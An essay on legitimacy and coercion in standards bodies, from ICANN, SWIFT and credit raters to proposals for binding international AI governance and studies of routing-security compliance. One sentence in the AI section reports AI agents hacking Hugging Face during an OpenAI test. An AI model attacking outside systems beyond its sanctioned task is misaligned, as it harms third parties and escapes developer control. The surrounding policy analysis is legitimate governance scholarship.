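Incentives explain so much that legitimacy may seem irrelevant, and keeping an established standard in place probably does require little of it. A network adopts a protocol because it expects others to, and once they have, it would be foolish not to, whatever its operators think of the IETF. Similarly, most drivers keep to the correct side of the road without having any opinion of whoever chose it.

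But incentives alone do not determine which standard the networks choose. In the protocol example, universal adoption and no adoption are both stable, and a rival protocol would add another possibility. A body whose earlier standards worked is more likely to get its proposal widely adopted. It may convince networks that others are more than 40 per cent likely to follow, while an unknown body with an equally good design may not. Legitimacy therefore matters most when a standard is new or when a body wants to replace an old one.

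People can also coordinate without a legitimate authority. They can meet at the clock at Grand Central, which has no claim to their deference, and a dominant company can make its own design the obvious choice by releasing it first. A body could even steer everyone when few of its followers think it is entitled to, because each of them only has to believe that the others will follow. Its position might be fragile, since one conspicuous failure could change what they expect of each other.

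Legitimacy probably matters more when the parties disagree about which standard to use. Stein compares two rules for cars that meet at a crossroads. One lets Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, and the other lets the car on the right go first. Both rules prevent collisions, but Volkswagen drivers have an obvious complaint about the first, because they always have to wait for Cadillacs, whereas under the second everyone waits sometimes. Crooked Timber (2024), an academic blog, describes a related argument by the political scientist Jack Knight that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think.

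In the contest between the two camps, a body that always chose camp A's standards would give camp A 3 and camp B 2 each time. A body that chose each camp's standards half the time would give both an average of 2.5. Camp B would follow either body if the alternative were a split, but it would have good reason to set up a rival to a body that always favoured camp A. Until it did, its compliance would reveal little about what it thought of the body, because it would use standard A whether it considered the choice fair or had no alternative.

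## The view that apparent consent hides other forms of pressure

Anyone who counted adoptions would record camp B as a willing user of standard A, although it had no better alternative. Sceptics think much apparently voluntary compliance is like this. They add that a body without the power to punish may not need it, because pressure can come from lenders, trade law and powerful states instead.

### Network power

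A shared standard becomes more valuable as more people use it. In *Network Power*, the political theorist Grewal (2008) argues that this growth can also eliminate the alternatives, so that people are still free to choose but have nothing else worth choosing. He calls this network power. For example, scientists from different countries who meet at a conference will probably speak English, which they learned less for its own qualities than because so many others speak it.

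Suppose every network must use either standard A or standard B, and each standard is worth 10 times the share of networks that use it. B's design is worth an extra 2 to one network. If half the networks use A, this network gains 5 from A and 7 from B, so it stays with B. Once more than 60 per cent use A, it does better to switch. Its move makes A slightly more attractive to every other network, including one that values B's design at an extra 6 and will switch only when A's share passes 80 per cent. If every network ends up using A, these two networks gain 10 each, whereas they would have gained 12 and 16 if every network had used B.

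Both networks switched voluntarily, and each helped narrow the choices of those that came after. Grewal thinks this explains why people disagree about whether a country that joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) is acting freely. He borrows a distinction from historians of empire between formal empire, in which somebody gives orders, and informal empire, in which nobody does but the weaker country's dependence leaves it few options. Grewal (2005) had earlier written in *Network power and global standardization* that the rise of a single standard "can be experienced as coercive".

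He also worries about who controls the winning standard. When people used Microsoft Word because their colleagues did, they gave one company a great deal of power over their working day without ever voting for it. The IETF's protocols are less troubling in this respect because anyone can build from them, but a network that doesn't use them is just as isolated.

### Pressure through third parties

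A body can also put pressure on people who do not recognise its authority, if someone they depend on does. Zürn argues that credit rating agencies brought Greece, and later Italy, to accept austerity in this way. Investors can't study every country's finances, so they rely on the agencies' ratings and demand more interest when a country's rating falls. A government that must borrow 50 billion euros at 7 per cent instead of 4 pays an extra 1.5 billion a year, even if it rejects the agency's judgement.

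The lenders genuinely defer to the agency, and they can monitor it and stop listening to it, but the Greek pensioner who bears the cost can do neither. Greece is a mixed case, though, because the euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund also made spending cuts an explicit condition of their rescue loans.

Published lists of servers that send spam work similarly. The publisher of such a list cannot block anyone's mail itself. But if the large mail providers reject messages from every server on the list, a small company whose server is listed has to satisfy the publisher or lose email contact with its customers.

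### How voluntary standards harden

A voluntary standard can become compulsory for manufacturers when governments write it into regulation. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that departs from one may have to defend itself in a trade dispute. If it loses and does not comply, the other side can get permission to retaliate.

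In 2002 Peru won such a dispute against the European Union, which allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly in European waters. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body run by two United Nations agencies, let other species carry the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". The EU argued that only standards adopted by consensus should count, but the WTO's appeal judges disagreed, and the voluntary standard helped defeat the European law.

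Government purchasing has a milder effect. Members of the WTO's procurement agreement are to base the technical specifications in their tenders on international standards where these exist. A supplier can legally ignore the standard but may lose the contract.

Private contracts can also make a voluntary standard mandatory. IETF engineers wrote the Registration Data Access Protocol, which is used to look up a domain name's registration details. The IETF cannot make anyone use it, but ICANN's contract requires registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to do so. ICANN's *2025 Enforcement Reasons for Registrars and Registries* lists three registrars that received breach notices for failing to implement it.

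### How the United States set up ICANN

ICANN's power comes from the root, a small file at the top of the domain name system. It lists suffixes, such as .com and .uk, and where to find the database for each. Nearly everyone's computer relies on this file, so most people can't reach addresses that use a suffix missing from it.

In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, the law professor Froomkin (2000) writes that the United States came to control the root more or less by accident. In 1972 a graduate student named Jon Postel proposed "a czar (me?)" to hand out certain numbers the network needed. Over the following decades he nearly became one, and defence department grants paid for the work. The company Network Solutions later took over registrations under an agreement with another federal agency, and from 1995 it could charge $50 a year for a name.

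Good .com names soon became scarce. Speculators registered the names of companies that were not yet online and offered to sell them to those companies. Postel wanted to add 150 suffixes in a single year, but trademark owners feared that they would have to fight speculators over their names under each one. European governments objected to depending on a file that the US government controlled.

Postel apparently tried to redirect the root away from the government's master copy, and backed down under pressure. Farrell and Newman (2019) report that US officials also blocked his plan for a global institution involving the ITU, and threatened him with criminal sanctions. In June 1998 the administration called for a private non-profit corporation to take over. ICANN was incorporated in California shortly afterwards, and the Department of Commerce lent it much of the government's authority by contract.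 Congress never passed a law on the matter. Farrell and Newman say the contract gave the United States a "controversial implicit veto", which it meant mainly to stop other governments from taking ICANN away from the private sector.

ICANN could now attach conditions to a place in the root. Registrars, and the registries that keep the database for each commercial suffix, had to accept these conditions on what Froomkin calls a "take-it-or-be-delisted basis". These companies passed the conditions on to their customers. Anyone who registered a .com name had to make their name, address and telephone number public. If a trademark owner anywhere complained, they also had to accept arbitration by a provider that the complainant chose from ICANN's list. These terms did not apply to country suffixes such as .uk.

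Froomkin thought the arrangement was illegal whether or not the Department of Commerce controlled ICANN's decisions. If it did, the department was regulating without the public consultation and court review that American law requires. If it did not, the department had handed public power to a private body. ICANN had no shareholders or competitors to restrain it, and at first individual registrants had no representatives on its board.

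ICANN tried several answers to such complaints. A 2010 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, summarises the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's account of them. ICANN first said that it only coordinated technical matters, but this became implausible once it was plainly making policy. It then adopted procedures that looked democratic and claimed to act by consensus, but Weinberg thinks those strategies failed too. In his view, ICANN finally won acceptance by becoming the kind of professional bureaucracy that its mostly business-minded constituents expected. That explains why those constituents see it as legitimate, but it gives a registrant whose telephone number is exposed little reason to think that legitimacy is deserved.

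The contracts still matter. In 2025 ICANN sent ten breach notices and eight termination notices to 13 registrars, and none to registries. Most of these cases were mundane, and unpaid fees were a reason for six of the terminations. The procedure is quick. According to ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), the registrar Netestate received a breach notice on 11 February, had until 4 March to fix the breach, and lost its accreditation on 17 April.

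Some cases involve conduct rather than money. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) accused the registrar Trustname of failing to act against abusive domain names or respond properly to reports about them. In late August, after four breach notices in 78 days by CircleID's count, ICANN gave notice that it would end Trustname's accreditation on 11 September. This is coercion, although few people would object to using it against a company that failed to deal with phishing.

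American oversight of ICANN lasted until the US government's contract ended on 1 October 2016. Other governments had pressed for a change for years, and in 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the US position more awkward. Farrell and Newman say Washington finally accepted that ICANN had to be separate.

### Weaponised interdependence

ICANN belongs to a wider pattern that Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence, in which, they write, "focal points of cooperation have become sites of control." *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers want to connect where most others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes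 through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. Its founders wanted something faster and safer than telex. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When an international body that fights money laundering asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained them by subpoena. This was easier because SWIFT kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia.

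In 2012, a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks, and the EU prohibited such services to the banks it had listed. SWIFT then disconnected those banks. Reconnection became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations. No bank had joined SWIFT to give the US or the EU the power to force such disconnections.

The United States has used the internet differently. It made extensive use of the traffic and data that pass through American companies, but Farrell and Newman find that it largely refrained from using chokepoints to cut others off. It lacked the domestic laws to make technology companies do so, and it believed an open internet served its interests. This restraint depended on American law and policy, over which other countries had little say.

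### Standards without recourse

The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that governing through networks and standards can also deprive people of the recourse that law normally offers. Someone who objects to a regulation can usually take it to a court, which has to give reasons and eventually settles the matter. A standard can determine the answer to an equally political question, such as whether strangers may see a registrant's address, but objectors have no such court to turn to. To change the standard, they may have to follow several bodies at once and learn the vocabulary of engineers or economists, which is easier for a large company than for a small charity.

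Opponents who defeat a rule in one forum may still face it in another. Cohen points out that when developing countries resisted stronger intellectual property rules at the WTO, American negotiators put the rules into separate trade agreements instead. Cohen adapts the old internet slogan that the network treats censorship as damage and routes around it, arguing that power treats regulation the same way.

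Her argument applies only partly to ICANN, which she thinks is somewhat more accountable than trade bodies. The company that wanted to run .xxx eventually won before an independent panel, and a registrant who loses an arbitration can still go to court. But both remedies take money and patience, which a person with one domain name may not have.

### Whether costly refusal is coercion

A defender of non-coercive bodies can reply that people may be worse off for refusing even when nobody has threatened them. A site owner who ignores web standards, for example, loses visitors. A useful test for coercion is whether somebody imposes the disadvantage to secure compliance and could remove it in return.

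| Case | Who imposes the cost of refusing | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant language or protocol | Nobody | No |
| Poor credit rating | Lenders protecting their own money | Not usually |
| Voluntary standard cited in a trade dispute | The government that retaliates | Yes, but not by the standards body |
| Registrar's contract | ICANN | Yes |
| Exclusion from SWIFT | The EU and the United States | Yes |

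Grewal could accept most of this, since he says that people are not forced, in the usual sense, to join a dominant network. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that all standards are coercive. It is less helpful in explaining why standard A won, or why a supposedly voluntary document can lead to trade sanctions.

Another reply is that people can revise or replace an open standard. Even the root depends on continued cooperation. Froomkin thought that if the United States deleted an enemy's suffix, the root servers abroad would stop copying the American file, so the tactic would work at most once. A commentary on CircleID similarly argues that if someone hijacked the root file, internet providers would ignore it.

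This safeguard works well against dramatic abuses but poorly against small ones, because no provider will split the internet over something like the privacy of registrants' telephone numbers. In the example above, a network that abandoned standard A alone after everyone had adopted it would give up 10 to gain 2. A standard is more often replaced through a new layer of technology than by users abandoning it together. Cohen observes that Windows still dominates personal computers, but web browsers gave programmers another way to reach the people who use them.

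ICANN's record since 2016 is the best evidence for the defence. If the system had depended on American power, the registries and server operators might have left once American oversight ended. They stayed, and ICANN has acted with some independence, for example by refusing Ukraine's 2022 request to disconnect Russia. But an established standard needs little support, so the transition is better evidence of what sustains ICANN than of what it took to create it. ICANN also kept its contracts and is still a California corporation under American law.

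### Why a weak body may need more legitimacy

The criticism still weakens one common argument for non-coercive bodies, that people would leave if they disapproved. A restaurant guide's publisher has reason to be careful because diners can buy another guide, but a domain name registrant can't switch to another root in the same way. When leaving is this hard, continued use is poor evidence of approval, and people need another way to correct the body, such as a say in its decisions or an affordable appeal. Surveys find fairly high confidence in ICANN among people who take part in it, but they are not the people most likely to lack a way to correct it.

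A body also has more to justify when it can foresee that others will enforce its recommendations. Zürn concedes that such authorities are to a significant extent tools by which powerful states control weaker ones, since only powerful states have the resources to enforce anything. If only enthusiasts will follow a standard, a committee can reasonably let them draft it. But after Peru's victory, the Codex commission had to take more care over how its standards named fish, and any government with a fishing fleet had a reason to send a lawyer to the drafting meetings.

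## The view that a body overseeing advanced AI needs binding powers

Many people who worry about advanced AI complain that no international body has coercive power over it. They want a body whose rules developers and states would have to follow, with penalties for those who refuse. Sceptics of internet governance make almost the opposite complaint, that much of the coercion behind it is hidden.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make one of the most detailed cases for binding powers. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking.

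In their view, a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Lesser systems can also harm people who had no part in building them. In the summer of 2026, during an OpenAI test, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that a biological agent designed with AI in one place could be released far away.

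A developer that holds back to prevent such harm may lose ground. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes similar pressure on governments, because states with looser rules might gain an edge and others might then loosen theirs.

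Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, denied to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that his company was locked in a race, and said it had "unilaterally slowed down in the past". But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they called for slower progress. A company can slow down and still release models, so this doesn't prove Altman wrong, but outsiders have no easy way to check his claim.

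The harm may also be irreversible. Countries often learn how to regulate a technology from its accidents, but Scher and colleagues fear that the hardest problems in controlling AI will appear only when systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. One country's refusal could defeat the purpose of an agreement, because the others would not be safe if that country built a dangerous system.

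### Which of these claims make AI safety a free-rider problem

AI safety is a free-rider problem because a developer bears the burden of its own precautions while others get most of the benefit. Suppose there are ten states. A state that skips precautions gains 4 but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which every state would lose 100. The added risk gives that state an expected loss of 1, so it comes out 3 ahead. If all ten skip precautions, each gains 4 but has an expected loss of 10.

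The problem can shrink as the disaster gets worse. If each state would lose 1,000 in the disaster, a state that skipped would itself expect to lose 10 as a result. No state that believed these figures would skip, with or without a treaty, but a state that thought the danger was a tenth as likely still would. For the worst risks, disagreement about the danger may therefore matter as much as selfishness, and a body that only publishes research could help to settle that disagreement.

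The claim about a single refusal leads to a different problem. Suppose one careless state creates the whole ten-percentage-point risk of a disaster in which each state would lose 100, and further careless states add nothing to that risk. A state that skips precautions while the other nine are careful gains 4 but has an expected loss of 10, so it stays careful. If another state has already skipped them, it still gains 4 by doing the same and adds no risk, so it skips them too. As in Stein's assurance game, the states mainly need to be sure that the others are being careful, which calls for inspections more than punishment, unless some state values the lead at more than 10.

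Irreversibility removes a remedy for free-riding, though it does not give anyone a reason to free-ride. Networks that filter each other's bad traffic can threaten to stop next year if one of them cheats. That threat is useless against a state whose cheating might leave nobody able to retaliate.

### What the proposed bodies could do

Some proposals for international AI bodies involve no coercion. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models, only one of which would set rules. The table lists these models alongside three stronger proposals.

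| Proposed body | What it could do | Who could penalise refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the climate panel | Assess the evidence and publish it | Nobody |
| AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN | Pool researchers and computing power | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | The collaborative, by withholding access |
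| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Member states, if they chose to |
| International AI Organization | Certify states whose regulation meets its standards | Member states, through trade limits |
| Inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards | Inspect data centres and report breaches | The Security Council or member states |
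| Treaty body proposed by Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, track chips and restrict research | Member states, through sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |

The powers of the Governance Organization would depend on how it monitored compliance. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, or let outsiders check their laws, or admit inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on.

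Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies and cover only civilian AI. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make it easier to protect industrial secrets.

Trade sanctions have their own free-rider problem, because each state would rather keep trading and let others enforce the rules. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. States could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. The members would do the coercing, while the organisation would only issue certificates, much as the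 Codex commission only writes food standards.

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, uses this precedent to argue for an AI institution. But the IAEA cannot punish violations itself and refers them to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto.

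Scher and colleagues would put those two countries in charge. Their treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a state refused to stop prohibited work, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting it.

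### Current advocates

Calls for binding rules on AI multiplied after September 2025, when more than 200 scientists and political leaders asked for them, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025). Their declaration suggested banning AI that copies itself and keeping AI out of nuclear command, but The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* notes that it did not propose a particular legal framework. Its supporters included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Robinson and Üzümcü later argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world should govern AI as it has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

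Others want superintelligence banned outright. The campaigner Andrea Miotti urges governments to do this now in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would impose a ban. Another bill, introduced by the American senator Bernie Sanders, would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

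A national ban leaves foreign developers free to continue. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, offers a partial solution. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. Countries would also close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements, so a foreign developer would have to comply to sell there.

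The companies have asked for less. At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for common testing standards, ways to verify what models can do, and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Altman asked for international standards and quick reporting of incidents. A non-coercive body could do much of this. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027, but it is unclear whether anyone would enforce them.

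### How AI differs from the internet

Non-coercive bodies have had their clearest success with the internet's core protocols, which differ from advanced AI in several ways.

| Feature | Core internet protocols | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for interconnection | A network is of little use alone | A developer can train and sell a model without agreeing anything with its rivals |
| Number of key actors | Tens of thousands of networks | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China, and a few chip suppliers |
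| Who bears the harm of ignoring the rules | Mainly the network that ignores them | Mainly outsiders, though the worst accidents would also hit the developer |
| Visibility of breaches | Connections fail, and others notice | Outsiders may not see what happens inside a data centre |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of contact with everyone else | Little, and perhaps an advantage, unless states restrict trade or chips |

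Most of this favours binding powers. But the small number of key actors could also help a weaker body, because a few developers can watch each other and bargain more easily than thousands can. Breaches are also partly visible. Scher and colleagues think inspections are practical because the most advanced training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

### Where AI resembles a network

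Some parts of AI are much more like the internet. For a traveller's AI agent to book a seat through an airline's agent, the makers of both agents need a common format for requests, payment and proof of identity. A company that insisted on its own format would cut its agents off from the others, so a recommended standard could spread without penalties.

Developers also have some reason to adopt shared evaluation methods voluntarily. A safety score is more useful if other developers have run the same test, and developers would rather run one test than a different one for each government. But agreeing on a test does not give a developer a reason to hold back a profitable model that fails it.

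Everyone gains from a common form for incident reports and from reading about other companies' accidents. Companies are less keen to report their own, since doing so invites bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. A voluntary body would probably find it easier to design the form than to persuade companies to fill it in.

The chip supply resembles the internet's root more than its protocols. Ho and colleagues observe that a small number of countries dominate both cloud computing and the chip supply chain. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already used this position to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of who owns AI chips, with a unique number for each chip, a little like the registries for internet addresses. Network operators register their addresses so that others can reach them, but a chip works just as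 well unregistered, so its owner might not sign up unless a law or a supplier required it.

### The defence of weaker bodies

A binding treaty is of little use if the most important states refuse to sign it. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be able to choose AI technology as it saw fit. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

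These are good reasons not to expect a treaty soon, but they don't show that a weaker body would do better. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed constraining AI with any new global governance structure, which seems to include one without penalties.

A related defence is that shallow agreements attract more members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe a dilemma of breadth against depth, in which a central body will probably have to restrict its membership to have strong rules, or weaken its rules to have many members. For example, the negotiators of the Paris Agreement relied mostly on pledges and reviews, with few legal obligations, so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The other states accepted a weaker agreement to include the United States, which later left anyway.

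Trade agreements can take in more countries and make deeper commitments at the same time, though slowly. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent in 1947. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months, but it produced cuts of 38 per cent among 125 parties. Countries had a reason to keep negotiating, because members had access to markets that outsiders could not count on. Trager and colleagues hope to create a similar incentive by starting with a small group of countries and letting others join.

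How much wide membership matters depends on the danger. A few chip-producing states could slow AI development almost everywhere, so a strict agreement among them alone might achieve a lot. If any leading developer could cause a disaster, a strict treaty without the United States or China would achieve little, and a vague declaration signed by both might achieve no more.

### Whether rules would date too quickly

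According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, argues that markets reward speed and that AI moves much faster than policy cycles. Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty, report that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone.

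Treaties can take longer than that. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Over eleven years, the same trend would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 177,000.

Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting the research behind the trend and by letting members change the limits later. A treaty could likewise settle who decides and leave the numbers to a technical committee. A weaker body would not necessarily act faster, since international standard-setting also tends to be slow, as Ho and colleagues point out. The pace of AI is therefore a much better argument against writing detailed rules into a treaty than against binding powers.

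### Whether soft agreements lead to hard ones

Some defenders of bodies without binding powers eventually want binding rules and see a weak agreement as the way to get them. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that states first agree on shared aims and principles, then add protocols for urgent problems such as threats to public safety. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) also examines the prospects for a framework convention. Even Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

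The best precedent is probably the treaties protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone and restricted trade in them with states that did not join. But conditions were unusually favourable. Scientists had just reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach.

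Climate agreements began in the same way but later became less binding. A framework convention in 1992 led to binding targets for rich countries under the Kyoto Protocol, but under the Paris Agreement each state chooses its own target. The ban on biological weapons is also discouraging, because it has bound its members since 1975 but they have never agreed on a system of inspections.

The closest case to advanced AI is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Cihon and colleagues listed international talks on them in early 2020, and Tallberg and colleagues reported in 2023 that negotiators were still struggling to define them. In September 2026, more than six years after Cihon and colleagues listed the talks, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a binding agreement that November, according to Future of Life Institute's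 *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026).

Nonbinding agreements therefore sometimes lead to binding ones, but these cases give little reason to expect it. Successes are also easier to remember than declarations that produced no binding agreement. As in the ozone case, there are few producers of AI, but there is no easy substitute for being ahead in AI, and experts disagree much more about the danger than they did about ozone depletion.

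A body without binding powers could even delay the creation of one that has them. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective institution can block better efforts, for example if governments point to it when asked to do more. That risk is probably smaller if the body spends its early years on work a treaty would need, such as developing testing methods and a register of chips. Inspectors could use both immediately, while a declaration of principles would give them nothing to build on.

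## Whether networks follow recommendations nobody enforces

Internet security offers some evidence of what a body can achieve without penalties. For more than twenty years, engineers have recommended ways to make networks safer, usually with no penalty for ignoring them, and researchers have measured who follows the advice. The recommendations differ in whether they mainly protect the network that adopts them or everyone else.

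### False routes and forged addresses

A network can claim another's addresses because the routing protocol cannot check who holds them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own. The announcement leaked abroad. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller block, so other networks sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours. Attackers have since claimed other networks' addresses on purpose, sometimes to steal cryptocurrency.

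Preventing this takes two steps by different networks. First, the holder of a block signs a record specifying which network may announce the block and how small a piece it may announce. The holder's regional registry certifies the key used to sign it. Other networks then validate routes by downloading these records and dropping any announcement that contradicts one. They still accept announcements for addresses that have no record, because rejecting them would cut off contact with everyone who hasn't signed. *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (APNIC, 2025) points out that signing does little unless others validate. Even together, these steps don't stop a network from falsely claiming to be on the path to the right destination.

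Forged source addresses are a separate weakness. Every packet of data carries a return address, which the sender can usually forge. An attacker who wants to knock a hospital's website offline can send small queries to thousands of public servers, giving the hospital's address as the return address. The servers then flood the hospital with replies much larger than the queries, and the hospital cannot easily tell where the attack began.

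The network where the attack starts could prevent it by dropping outgoing packets whose return address is not one of its own. The IETF has recommended this since 2000. A network that does this pays for the work but is still just as exposed to floods that start elsewhere.

### What MANRS members do

In 2014 a group of network operators started MANRS, short for Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security. Members promise to keep a public database record of the routes they announce and to block false announcements from their customers. Cloud and content companies must also block traffic with forged source addresses, but this is optional for internet providers.

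*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent study of whether members keep these promises. MANRS did not enforce them rigorously. Its host, the Internet Society, sent members private monthly reports and declined to publish individual failures. Even so, over 95 per cent of member networks met the registration requirement in May 2022, and over 83 per cent met the requirement to filter routes.

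The filtering figure overstates the members' compliance, because a network that carries no one else's routes has nothing to block and passes automatically. This was true of 347 of the 451 small members. Of the 435 members that did carry customers' routes, 301 (69 per cent) passed, but none of the 24 large ones did.

But the test was also strict, because a single bad announcement was enough to fail. For the median large member, only 2.5 per cent of the customer routes it passed on broke the rules. An update, APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023), found that the members failing in November 2022 carried almost all the address space that members passed on for others, but only 1.5 per cent of it had incorrect registrations.

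Some failures were probably oversights. Du and colleagues told six large operators about their bad announcements, and five replied. Two had found the cause and later fixed it, and the other three were investigating. At two of the five, the people who replied had not heard of the monthly reports.

### Whether membership makes the difference

Members' compliance says little about MANRS unless non-members behave worse. The gap between them in May 2022 depended on the practice.

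| Measure | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Address space with signed records | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| Address space that met the registration rule | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| Medium-sized networks that passed on no route contradicting a signed record | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Large networks that passed on no such route | 11 of 24 | 31 of 86 |

MANRS members had signed far more of their addresses. The gap in registration is smaller because the rule also accepts entries in older, less accurate databases, which most networks already use. Medium-sized members filtered no better than other networks of their size, and there are so few large members that their advantage could easily be chance. However, only 14 per cent of routes that contradicted a signed record tended to travel through members rather than non-members, compared with 34 per cent of valid routes, so members as a group do seem to block more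 false routes.

Showing that joining MANRS caused any of this is harder, because careful networks may be more likely to join. Much of the rise in members' signing after 2020 came from a new programme for cloud and content companies, including Amazon and Cloudflare. These companies employ many security engineers and might well have signed anyway. Signing can also spread without MANRS. By November 2022, members were ahead of non-members in every region except Asia and the Pacific, where many non-members in Japan and Taiwan had signed, possibly because of local campaigns.

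### Filtering that protects other people

Filtering out packets with forged source addresses is a harder test of voluntary guidance, because the network doing the filtering gets so little from it. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), report results from the Spoofer project, whose volunteers run a program that tries to send forged packets from whatever network they are using. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let some forged packets out. The researchers found no measurable improvement over the previous decade.

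MANRS members were no more likely than anyone else to filter out forged packets, although 159 of the 205 member organisations had publicly committed to it. In tests that visitors had probably run, 25.0 per cent of 108 member networks let forged packets out, compared with 22.0 per cent of networks in general on the count used for this comparison. In tests that members had probably run on themselves, only 11 of 99 networks failed. MANRS asks applicants to submit a test result, so members may have fixed only the part they tested. They may have done so in good faith, since some operators believed they filtered everywhere but had missed part of the network or acquired a gap in an equipment upgrade.

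*SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) examined why some providers filter more than others. It estimated the share of address space that let forged packets out for each of 250 consumer internet providers in 61 countries, all with at least some unfiltered addresses. The regression explained about half the variation.

Providers that had signed at least one route record had an unfiltered share about 27 per cent lower than otherwise similar providers that had signed none. The paper's figure of 31 per cent is a coefficient from a logarithmic model that was not converted to a percentage change. The share was also about 15 per cent lower for each extra point a provider's country scored on the ITU's ten-point index of digital development. Larger providers mostly did worse, probably because their networks are more complicated. Revenue and subscription prices made no significant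 difference.

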